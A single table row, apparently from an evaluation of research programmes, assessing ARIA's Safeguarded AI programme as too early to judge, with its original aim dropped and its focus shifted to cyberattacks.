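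| Safeguarded AI | Too early to say. ARIA has dropped the original aim | Too early to say | Unknown. Companies are now doing similar work | Too early to say. The main target is now cyberattacks |
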